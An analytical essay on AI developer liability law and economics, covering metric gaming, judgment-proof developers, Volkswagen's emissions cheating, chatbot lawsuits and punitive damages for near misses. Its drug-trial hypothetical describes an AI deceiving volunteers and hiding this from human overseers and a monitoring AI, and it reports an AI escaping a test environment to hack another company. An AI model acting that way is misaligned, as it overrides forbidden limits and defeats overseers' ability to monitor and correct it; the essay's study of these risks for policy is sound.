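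The two sides differ little on cases like one they both consider, in which an AI agent commits fraud while trying to make an online business profitable for an innocent user. Negligence law normally gives the victim no claim, because companies have no general duty to avoid causing a stranger purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan would create a new duty to take care not to release agents that behave in ways that would be criminal or intentionally tortious in a human. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that goes further. It would make the original developer liable, however careful it had been, if the agent's conduct would be a tort in a human and neither the user nor a company that had modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

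The remaining difference matters for gaming because, under the malfunction doctrine, the developer can still answer the victim's evidence with evidence of care, most obviously its evaluation scores. Even the stronger version of the doctrine only shifts the burden of proof. Under the Rhode Island bill, the scores wouldn't help. Ramakrishnan says he is open to strict liability for egregious malfunctions, partly because they are such strong evidence of carelessness that the rule would do little damage to useful products. Those malfunctions are probably where strict liability would work best as a check on gaming. The case for it is much weaker when the harm comes from someone else's misuse.

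### What lowers the chance of paying

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but still has to connect the harm to the developer. The probability *q* that the developer has to pay depends on whether the victim can clear several hurdles.

Harm is sometimes easy to trace to an AI system. If a fully autonomous car hits a barrier, Choi writes, there is little doubt that the autonomous driving caused the crash. Tracing harm is much harder after a cyberattack, though logs can help if the attacker used the model through the developer's own service. A developer that had published the weights for anyone to download would have no such logs. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release. He thinks negligence partly offsets that incentive because a jury might find the choice itself careless, whereas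 under strict liability the choice would not add to the developer's liability.

Under negligence, unlike strict liability, the plaintiff must also show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If the developer cut its safety testing short, for example, the plaintiff has to show that longer testing would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model. Weil has argued that proving this will often be impossible with systems that nobody fully understands.

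Ramakrishnan answers that courts relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For example, when a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further. It held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury could infer that the negligence caused it. But judges relax the requirement most readily when the evidence of carelessness is strong, and a developer that has gamed a metric to get an impressive score has weakened that evidence.

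A developer could also defend itself by blaming the person who misused the model. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies would struggle to argue that, because they have publicly acknowledged that criminals could misuse their models. But courts have also protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse because they thought such liability socially undesirable, so different states may reach different answers for AI. Choi thinks a developer has a better defence if someone else retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. He finds it much less persuasive for a developer to blame the model's own unpredictability, because the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls.

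The theft of model weights is a partial exception. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that those who hold anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A court could reason the same way about a stolen model. Weil concedes that companies may be unable to keep out a foreign state's hackers, however much they expect to pay in damages, so he would add security rules and direct government help.

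Some harms would probably never reach a verdict. Suppose a model helps criminals steal $200 each from a million people. The total is $200 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $200. A class action can combine small claims, provided the victims find out that the model was involved. Other harms fall outside tort law, such as election interference, which usually injures no one in a way a court recognises. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would make Meta pay for that, even if its release started the chain of events. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair.

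A lawsuit can last years or even decades, and the delay weakens deterrence even when the plaintiff wins. If a company can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a dollar it must pay in twelve years costs it only about 32 cents today, unless the court adds interest. Most claims that could succeed settle before judgment, which brings the payment forward but usually reduces it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note, however, that the prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit can itself make companies more careful.

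A developer can also lower its chance of having to pay damages by not studying the dangers of its systems, which Ramakrishnan considers one of the most serious defects of liability. An internal study that finds a danger may help a victim prove causation, and it shows that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. One reply is that under strict liability the company owes compensation whether or not it knew, so it has less to gain from ignorance. Ramakrishnan grants this only in part, since the study could still help prove causation and lead a jury to award more. Weil also replies that a company that must pay for accidents has a reason to find out how to prevent them. The company probably gains more from learning about a danger early if victims are likely to trace the harm without its research, and more from staying ignorant if they aren't. Ramakrishnan suggests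 that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate a harm or to hire independent evaluators, but he concludes that only a regulator with the power to require investigation can solve the problem.

### The one-third threshold

In the running example, the developer goes back to gaming the metric if it expects to pay less than about $3.3 billion after a disaster. The full bill is $10 billion, so under strict liability that happens once *q* falls below one third.

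| Chance of having to pay | Total cost of gaming | Total cost of real work | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $210m | $110m | Real work |
| 50% | $110m | $85m | Real work |
| 33% | $77m | $77m | Equal |
| 20% | $50m | $70m | Gaming |

The developer in the table games the evaluation because it will probably never have to pay the $10 billion. Insolvency plays no role, since the developer could pay the full amount.

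One third is a harder target than it may sound, because a victim has to succeed at several steps in a row. Suppose a victim must find out that the model was involved, decide to sue, prove that the model caused the harm, and persuade the court that the misuse was foreseeable. If 75 percent of the victims who reach each step complete it, only 32 percent of all victims win.

If the developer had a one-in-three chance of having to pay, Shavell's correction for the chance of escaping a lawsuit would raise the award to $30 billion. This would work only if courts ordered that award and the developer could pay it.

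By the same arithmetic, gaming is unprofitable under negligence when *q* × *s* is above one quarter, where *s* is the probability that the court detects the gaming and *q* is the probability that the victim clears all the other hurdles. Under strict liability, gaming is unprofitable when *q* is above one third. So in this example negligence is the better deterrent only if courts detect more than three gamed scores in four. That detection rate seems optimistic when the regulator, with its own technical staff, has already missed the gaming. The comparison is also generous to negligence, because it leaves out the extra causal hurdle and assumes that courts never punish a developer that did the real work.

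### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen gamed a safety metric for years while it had plenty of money to pay for the harm. American regulators measured the nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust during a standard laboratory test. These gases damage people's health, so the reading served as a surrogate for illness and early death. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

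Volkswagen began selling the cars in the United States in 2008. Engineers at West Virginia University measured the excess emissions on the road in 2013 and published their results in 2014. The Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015, about seven years after the first sales. The cheating was uncovered by the engineers' tests of the cars in normal use, not by a victim's lawsuit, much as users caught the mismatch in Llama 4.

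The US Justice Department announced the two largest American settlements in June 2016 and January 2017. Together they came to about $19 billion.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying back or fixing cars and compensating owners | Up to $10.0bn |
| Criminal and civil penalties | $4.3bn |
| Projects to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution | $2.7bn |
| Investment in zero-emission vehicles | $2.0bn |
| Compensation for people who breathed the exhaust | None |

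Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution up to then would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, at a social cost of around $450 million. Volkswagen agreed to pay roughly forty times that amount, but none of it went to the people whose health suffered. The part that came closest to compensating them was the $2.7 billion for pollution projects, which Volkswagen paid because the government, rather than the victims, sued.

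Someone with heart disease cannot show that her illness came from Volkswagens rather than from all the other traffic. Volkswagen therefore had almost no chance of having to compensate her, so liability for the ultimate harm would have given it almost no reason to stop cheating on emissions tests. Nearly all the money it paid was for breaking rules against deceiving buyers and regulators, which courts can enforce without tracing an injury to its cause. Even those rules didn't stop Volkswagen in time, because a large penalty deters only managers who expect to be caught.

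A single AI disaster that left logs and a known sequence of events would be much easier to trace than harm from diesel exhaust. But if a model made fraud slightly more common everywhere, the harm would be hard to trace, as with the diesel cars, and a penalty for gaming the test would probably do more than liability for the losses.

### The first chatbot suits

People who say that chatbots injured them or their relatives have begun to test these rules. The first major case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product. That ruling matters because it brought the case under product liability law, which has a reputation for strictness but mixes strict rules with rules close to negligence. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to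 settle *Garcia* and four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed the Raine family's in California courts on a single day in November 2025. In December a bank sued the company, alleging that a man killed his mother after ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. OpenAI is contesting the Raine case, relying on its test results and disputing causation by alleging that Adam Raine was already mentally ill.

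Product liability would not cover every danger, even if other courts follow the Florida ruling. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes something. It would not apply if someone stole a model from its developer, or if a model escaped during internal testing, as happened in July 2026 when an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Negligence could apply in both situations.

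The chatbot suits test whether developers pay under conditions that favour the plaintiffs, because the victims are known, the conversations leave a written record, and no criminal's actions came between the company and the injury. Character.AI agreed to settle five of these cases before a jury heard them, so they will not produce a verdict on how much weight a good safety score deserves.

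## What if the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

Even a developer that is certain to lose in court can pay only what it owns. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. A company that can easily pay ordinary claims can still be judgment-proof for a huge disaster.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) provides the standard model. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything the person has. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care. Above some level of assets, it takes some care, and the amount rises with its assets.

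Such an injurer also takes on activities it should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose at most $100 million.

In the running example, a strictly liable developer does the real safety work only if it expects to pay more than about $3.33 billion, a third of the harm, after a disaster. It therefore needs more than that in assets. A developer with $4 billion would still have a reason to do the work, though the victims would be left $6 billion short of full compensation.

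This assumes the developer would certainly have to pay. If the chance were only even, it would need $6.67 billion in assets. Courts could try to make up for the chance that the developer escapes liability by doubling the award to $20 billion, but a developer with $5 billion would still pay at most $5 billion.

A developer can also take the right amount of care and still release a model it should hold back. In the earlier example, a release brought in $80 million, and a fully liable developer held the model back because even the cheapest way to release it cost $110 million. A developer that could pay at most $3.5 billion would do the real safety work and release the model, because it would expect to pay only $17.5 million in damages and make a profit of $2.5 million, even though society would lose $30 million.

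Shavell found that injurers underinvest in care less under negligence, because a careful injurer owes nothing. If courts could always recognise real safety work, the developer would compare $60 million for real work with $10 million plus 2 percent of its assets for gaming. It would then do the real work with assets of only $2.5 billion.

### A trillion-dollar catastrophe

Suppose a more capable model could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The developer's safety work has already cut the probability to 0.5 percent. A further measure would cost $2 billion and reduce the probability to 0.1 percent.

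The measure is worth $4 billion to society, which is 0.4 percent of $1 trillion. It is worth only $0.4 billion to a firm with $100 billion in assets, which is 0.4 percent of those assets. The measure would pay for itself only if the firm had more than $500 billion in assets.

In general, when the harm *h* is larger than the firm's assets *y*, the firm takes a precaution only if the benefit to society is more than *h*/*y* times the cost. Real safety work in the $10 billion example was worth three times its cost, so a firm would do it if its assets were more than a third of the harm. The $2 billion measure is worth only twice its cost, so the firm's assets would have to be more than half of the harm. A firm with $100 billion that could cause $1 trillion of harm will take only precautions worth more than ten times their cost. If it could cause $10 trillion of harm, they must be worth more than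 a hundred times their cost. Liability still gives the firm a reason to take cheap and very effective precautions, but not more expensive ones.

Liability gives a firm even less reason to take precautions that limit the damage from an accident instead of preventing it. Suppose the firm could spend $500 million on a way to shut down every copy of its model quickly, which would reduce the cost of a catastrophe from $1 trillion to $200 billion. If the probability of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent, this precaution is worth $4 billion to society but nothing to a firm with $100 billion, because the firm would lose everything in either case.

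In the extreme case of human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the developer would pay no damages however much it owned. When the AI developer Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The people who run a developer would die too, which gives them a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on liability.

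Liability for smaller disasters might still help indirectly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that if the risks of smaller catastrophes and of extinction are correlated, reducing one should reduce the other. Ordinary damages would give developers no incentive to take a precaution that works only against extinction, so some people want courts to charge for that risk in advance through punitive damages in smaller cases.

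### Which developers could pay $20 billion?

Trout asked which AI developers could absorb a sudden liability of about $20 billion. He chose that figure because he considers it the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which he says did not fund the research. Most of his figures date from mid-2025.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Size | Could it pay $20bn? |
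|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Hundreds of billions each | Net assets of hundreds of billions each | Yes |
| OpenAI | $3.7bn in 2024 | Valued at $300bn | Unclear |
| Anthropic | About $2bn | Valued at about $60bn | Probably not, unless investors provided more money |
| xAI | About $0.1bn | Valued at $80bn | More likely than the other start-ups |
| Scale AI, Mistral, Imbue | Less than $0.01bn to $0.9bn | Valued at $1bn to $13bn | Probably not |

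xAI did better than its revenue would suggest because it controlled a large supercomputer and had the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest man.

Several of these answers are now out of date. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic held $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, so a $20 billion bill would have taken nearly all of it. By 30 June 2026, it held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its stock-market listing in November was due to raise about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, these sums come to about $211 billion, more than ten times the $20 billion bill, before anything Anthropic has earned or spent since June.

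OpenAI's position is less certain because its June filing for a listing was confidential. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company raised $122 billion in March 2026. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that it spent $34 billion in 2025 while earning $13 billion in revenue. If OpenAI received all the money it raised in March, it could probably pay $20 billion today.

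xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. It too could probably pay. The small start-ups are the likeliest to fail the test. Mistral's yearly revenue was only about $30 million in Trout's figures, so a $20 billion bill would be more than 600 times as large.

Trout concluded that a shortage of assets is not the main thing weakening developers' incentives, though he had previously argued that it was. Current finances strengthen his conclusion for a $20 billion disaster, but he chose that figure as a limit on insurance, not as an estimate of how bad a catastrophe could be. None of the four large technology companies could pay $1 trillion, because their net assets are in the hundreds of billions. With Anthropic's $211 billion at stake, the $2 billion measure in the example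 would be worth about $0.84 billion to the company, which is still less than the measure costs.

### Why market value overstates what victims could collect

A developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe that costs less than its market value. Investors valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, but the price of its shares depends mostly on the profits investors expect in future. If it caused a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would probably lose many of those profits, because customers would leave and governments might shut down its models. It could still raise money by selling new shares, but only at whatever price investors would then pay.

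Share values can also change quickly without any disaster. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed some financial details, some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). That $500 billion drop is more than twice the cash Anthropic could have offered victims after its listing.

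An AI company's assets may also be hard to sell. Trout notes that most of the start-ups' assets are intangible, such as algorithms and brands, or consist of what their employees know. Those employees can leave for a competitor, since California law doesn't enforce agreements that forbid it. OpenAI spent just $46 million in a quarter on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Victims therefore couldn't expect to collect much from the sale of its buildings and equipment.

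Victims would compete with other creditors for the developer's money. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, almost four times its cash. Anthropic has also promised some parties to cover certain losses without limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral usually come first, and victims share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. If $200 billion remained and the developer owed $1 trillion to victims and $250 billion to suppliers, each would receive 16 cents on the dollar, so the victims would get $160 billion.

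The Deepwater Horizon oil spill is a useful benchmark for what a single company can pay. An explosion on the drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. By early 2018 BP put its total costs at about $65 billion before tax, including the clean-up, fines and compensation. BP survived, although this was more than three times the amount in Trout's test.

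But BP had oilfields it could sell, and its other wells kept earning money while it paid. Its settlement of about $20 billion with the US government and five states also let it spread the payments over more than fifteen years. Even so, its shares lost about half their value in the ten weeks after the explosion. Anthropic's cash alone would now cover a bill the size of BP's, but a $1 trillion catastrophe would cost about fifteen times as much.

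### What the owners stand to lose

How strongly liability deters a developer depends on how much its owners expect to lose, which can be much more than victims could collect in compensation. If a catastrophe destroyed a company worth $2 trillion, its shareholders would lose $2 trillion, even if the victims collected only a tenth of that. The measure that cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points would then save the owners $8 billion in expected losses, so they would be willing to spend $2 billion on it.

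This is a serious objection to using Shavell's model for AI. Trout makes a similar point when he criticizes the model for counting only a firm's current assets and ignoring its future profits. He does not think the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident.

The value of future profits can also make a company less careful. Trout argues that for many AI start-ups the most obvious threat to survival is falling behind competitors. Suppose a delay for safety work would cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points but add 1 percentage point to the chance of losing the whole business to a rival. For a company worth $2 trillion, the delay would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by $8 billion but increase the expected loss from competition by $20 billion.

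The owners' loss also has an upper limit. Once a catastrophe is bad enough to wipe out the company, they gain nothing from making it less severe. Customers and governments, rather than courts, would impose much of this loss, so owners would have a reason to take care even without liability.

### Moving the danger to a poorer company

So far the developer's assets have been fixed, but a company can choose which assets to put at risk. Under limited liability, shareholders, including parent companies, usually lose no more than they invested. In the $10 billion example, a rich developer could have a subsidiary with $100 million in assets release the model. Gaming would cost the subsidiary $12 million, including expected damages, and real work would cost $60.5 million.

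Companies seem to have done this with other hazards. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to substances that cause cancer, and examined how the number of small firms changed between 1967 and 1980, when companies faced growing liability for diseases caused by such exposure. These diseases can take decades to appear, by which time a small firm may have closed. The paper estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 percent. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) summarises evidence that large firms prefer to buy inputs that are dangerous to make from small firms with few assets, and that some set up subsidiaries for the purpose.

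The 20 percent figure may overstate the effect of liability, because hazardous industries differ from safer ones in other ways that may also have caused small firms to multiply there.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, isolated the cause better by studying the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). In that case, the Supreme Court narrowed the conditions under which a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling gave new protection to parents in parts of the country where courts had held them liable more readily, and changed little for other parents. Akey and Appel compared the emissions of the two groups' subsidiaries before and after the decision. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parents gained protection, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control rather than because they produced more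 goods.

This is good evidence that companies take less care when their owners have less to lose, although the effect is modest. We can't infer from it how much less care an AI subsidiary would take, because ordinary pollution differs from a catastrophe and regulators continued to limit emissions after the ruling, but the direction is probably the same.

The obvious remedy is to make the parent company pay. Pommey models an owner who hires an agent to prevent accidents but can't observe the agent's effort. Pommey shows that how a regulator divides a penalty between them matters if the agent might be unable to pay, although earlier economists had argued that the two could undo any division by adjusting their contract. Any part of the penalty that the agent can't pay reduces what the owner and agent together expect to lose, so the agent makes less effort. To make accidents as unlikely as possible,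 the regulator should charge the whole penalty to the owner. If the agent has most of the bargaining power, however, this can lead to more care than is worth its cost.

Shavell also considered requiring a minimum level of assets before a company may start a risky activity. This stops poor companies from taking risks they can't pay for, but also excludes some that would behave well. In the running example, requiring developers to have $10 billion before releasing the model would shut out a start-up willing to do the real safety work and easily able to afford the $50 million of expected harm. Compulsory insurance would exclude fewer such companies, since a developer would need only enough money for the premium.

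### Can a shortage of assets lead to too much care?

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that an injurer that might go bankrupt can instead spend too much on care. The money it spends on precautions is no longer available to victims if an accident happens. Since the injurer would have lost that money in bankruptcy anyway, the victims in effect pay part of the cost of the precautions.

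Suppose a firm owns *y*, spends *x* on care, and loses everything that remains if an accident happens. With probability *p*(*x*) of an accident, its expected wealth is:

(1 − *p*(*x*)) × (*y* − *x*)

An extra dollar of care costs the owners a dollar only if no accident happens, so its expected cost is 1 − *p* dollars, where *p* is the probability of an accident. If accidents happened 40 percent of the time, the owners would get a 40 percent discount on safety. For a firm that couldn't pay for the full harm, this discount would outweigh the shortage of assets whenever the assets left after paying for care were worth more than 60 percent of the harm.

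The effect almost disappears for a rare catastrophe. In the trillion-dollar example, the $2 billion measure leaves a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, so the discount on it is $2 million. That lowers the assets a firm needs before it will take the measure from $500 billion to $499.5 billion. Shavell left the effect out of his 1986 model because he considered it unimportant.

### A modest minimum standard

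If a firm is too poor for liability to work properly, a regulator may not need to order it to take every worthwhile precaution. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) shows that a less demanding rule can sometimes make the threat of damages effective again.

A developer with $2.4 billion in assets could cause the same $10 billion disaster. It can game the metric, do the full $60 million of safety work, or now do either of two intermediate amounts. Under negligence, the court recognises the full work and accepts nothing less. The table gives the developer's total cost, including expected damages.

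| Spending | Probability of disaster | Total under negligence | Total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m (gaming) | 2% | $58m | $58m |
| $30m | 1.3% | $61.2m | $61.2m |
| $50m | 0.75% | $68m | $68m |
| $60m (full work) | 0.5% | $60m | $72m |

Under negligence, gaming the metric is the developer's cheapest choice, but only by $2 million. If the regulator requires at least $30 million of precautions, gaming is no longer an option. The developer's cheapest choice is then to do the full $60 million of safety work, because doing so frees it from owing damages. The regulator requires only half of that work, and the threat of a lawsuit leads the developer to do the rest.

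De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci add that the regulator doesn't have to enforce its minimum very strictly. If regulation were the only incentive, the expected fine for skipping the extra $20 million of precautions would have to be at least $20 million. With liability as well, the expected fine needs to be only slightly more than $2 million, because the developer already expects to pay damages if it skips them. The regulator also needs less information, since any minimum between about $30 million and $60 million has the same effect.

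The regulator's minimum has to be higher for a poorer developer. A developer with $500 million in assets that spent $50 million would have a total cost of $53.75 million, so it would stop there instead of doing the full work. As a developer's assets shrink, the regulator itself has to require nearly all of the work.

The minimum must also consist of precautions that an inspector can check directly, such as secure servers or a tested way to shut down a model. If the minimum is another score that the developer can game for $10 million, the developer stays in the first row of the table.

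The minimum needed also depends on how reliably the court detects a shortfall. With a minimum of $30 million, the developer does the full work only if the court would detect a shortfall more than 96 percent of the time, but at $50 million that threshold falls to 56 percent. A cautious regulator would therefore set the minimum well above the lowest level that works in theory.

Under strict liability, however, the total cost in the last column keeps rising with each step, because even a careful developer has to pay for a disaster. If the regulator required $30 million of precautions, the developer would spend exactly that.

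De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci found that a low minimum requirement can still work under strict liability if precautions reduce the size of the harm. Lifeboats, for example, reduce the number of deaths in a shipwreck, whereas radar makes a wreck less likely. Requiring a ship to carry some lifeboats can make it worthwhile for the owner to provide enough of them.

Suppose a strictly liable firm with $100 billion in assets has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A basic shutdown system would cost $100 million and limit the harm to $200 billion. A complete one would cost $450 million and limit it to $20 billion. Because the firm can't pay more than $100 billion in damages, its total expected cost is $500 million with neither system, $600 million with the basic one, and $550 million with the complete one. Without a rule, it installs neither. If the regulator requires at least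 the basic system, the firm installs the complete one, which is cheaper overall because it limits the damages to an amount the firm can pay and survive.

The $2 billion measure in the earlier example only makes the catastrophe less likely. Under strict liability, a firm with $100 billion would do no more than the minimum, so the regulator would have to require the measure.

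## Can damages in near-miss cases charge for catastrophes in advance?

If a catastrophe bankrupts an AI developer, victims can collect only what is left. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe. The developer would compensate the victims of this near miss and also pay for the larger risk it had imposed on everyone else.

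### The drug trial

Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

The company wanted honest recruitment, so the lawsuit shows that its system will use forbidden means to finish a task. The system revealed this in a single drug trial. A system with larger goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage, and the company probably couldn't have been confident beforehand that its system would fail in the harmless way. Weil would make the company pay damages for taking that risk.

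Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is 0.2 percent of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Punitive damages equal to that amount would give each of the 100 participants $20 million.

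A charge like this could change the firm's decision in the earlier trillion-dollar example. The firm had $100 billion in assets and wouldn't spend $2 billion on a safety measure that would cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. If it were certain to face a near-miss case first, the measure would lower its punitive damages from $5 billion to $1 billion, so the firm would gain by paying for the measure.

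### When near misses are rare

The $2 billion award is correct only if every deployment that carries this risk leads to a near-miss lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for $2 billion of expected harm. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion in each case. This increase is Shavell's correction for injurers who escape a lawsuit, except that here most developers escape because their deployments caused no smaller harm to sue over.

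In general, let *w* be the chance of a near-miss lawsuit, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *h* its cost. The expected charge equals the expected harm when the award is:

*h* ÷ (*w*/*p*)

The fraction *w*/*p* is the number of near-miss lawsuits for each catastrophe. The table applies this to the drug trial.

| Deployments that lead to a near-miss lawsuit | Lawsuits per catastrophe | Expected charge if the award is $2bn | Award needed |
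|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | $2bn | $2bn |
| 1 in 10 | 50 | $200m | $20bn |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | $20m | $200bn |

An award of $20 billion would reach the limit of what Trout thought commercial insurers could cover for one company, and an award of $200 billion would take nearly all the cash Anthropic could have had after its listing. If near misses are rare enough, punitive damages for them become as hard to collect as damages for the catastrophe itself.

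Weil recognises this limit. He writes that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he estimated that current insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion. With that cap, even 50 lawsuits per catastrophe would cover a harm of only $500 billion, half the amount in his example.

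Very small probabilities can also produce enormous awards. In the same interview, Weil imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today. The developer would owe $81 billion even if a near miss were certain to come first.

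Weil says in the interview that the law needs only a high probability that each dangerous system will produce a near miss before it causes a catastrophe, not thousands of near misses. He adds that if the rule is clear in advance, companies may take enough care that no such case ever reaches court, because expecting to pay damages changes their decisions. That is right, but how much they expect to pay depends on the probability that a near miss will come first.

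### Two readings of the formula

The drug-trial sum makes no adjustment for near misses that never happen. The general formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* does, at least as he defines its terms. Each plaintiff would receive punitive damages of:

*N* × (*c*/*C*) × (*e*/*E*)

Here *N* is the expected uninsurable harm, *c* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C* is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The last fraction, which concerns gaming, equals 1 when all the victims suffer the same kind of injury, as in the drug trial.

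If a near miss was certain, *C*, the expected payable harm, is $10 million. Each participant's $100,000 loss is a hundredth of *C*, so each receives $20 million. If the chance of a near miss was one in ten, *C* is only $1 million. Each participant's loss is then a tenth of *C*, so each receives $200 million, and the 100 awards total the $20 billion needed.

But Weil also suggests a simpler way to estimate *C*. He says a company would presumably withdraw a system that had failed in this way, so a court need only estimate how much payable harm the system has actually done. In the drug trial that is $10 million, whatever the chance of a near miss was, so the total falls back to $2 billion. In the one-in-ten case, this shortcut gives only a tenth of the full deterrence that his definition gives.

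To follow the definition, a court would have to estimate how many equally dangerous systems never fail in a small way. Those systems produce no lawsuits, so the court would have little evidence about them.

### Suppressing the small failures

A near miss is an intermediate event, like damage to a reactor core. A court that charged for near misses would be using them as a surrogate metric for catastrophe, and a developer could reduce their number without reducing the danger.

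The developer of the drug-trial system might add a filter that blocks false statements in its messages to volunteers. The system would then injure fewer people and lead to fewer lawsuits, but it could be just as likely to deceive its overseers about something more important.

Suppose the developer has $100 billion in assets, a 10 percent chance of a near-miss lawsuit and a 0.2 percent chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe. The filter costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a lawsuit to 1 percent. Real safety work costs $500 million and halves the chance of catastrophe, but leaves the chance of a lawsuit unchanged. Suppose also that the court always calculates the award correctly. The table leaves out compensatory damages, which are tiny by comparison.

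| | Chance of catastrophe | Correct award | Expected payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2% | $20bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| Real safety work | 0.1% | $10bn | $1bn | $1.5bn |
| Filter | 0.2% | $200bn, but the firm can pay only $100bn | $1bn | $1.05bn |
| Both | 0.1% | $100bn | $1bn | $1.55bn |

The developer's cheapest choice is the filter alone, which does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. A correct award rises as near misses become rarer, which would cancel the filter's benefit to the developer if it could pay any amount. It can't, so suppressing near misses lets it escape half the charge. Once it has the filter, it gains nothing from real safety work, because it would lose everything in a near-miss case with or without that work.

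Weil concedes the general point, telling AXRP that he worries companies might "iron out all the practically compensable cases without actually solving the catastrophic risk". In his 2024 essay, he lists this as one way his proposal could fail, though he sees no strong reason to expect it.

The last fraction in his formula is meant to help. In it, *e* is an elasticity that measures how much preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk, *e* is 1, and if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. *E* is the average elasticity across all the payable harms the system might do.

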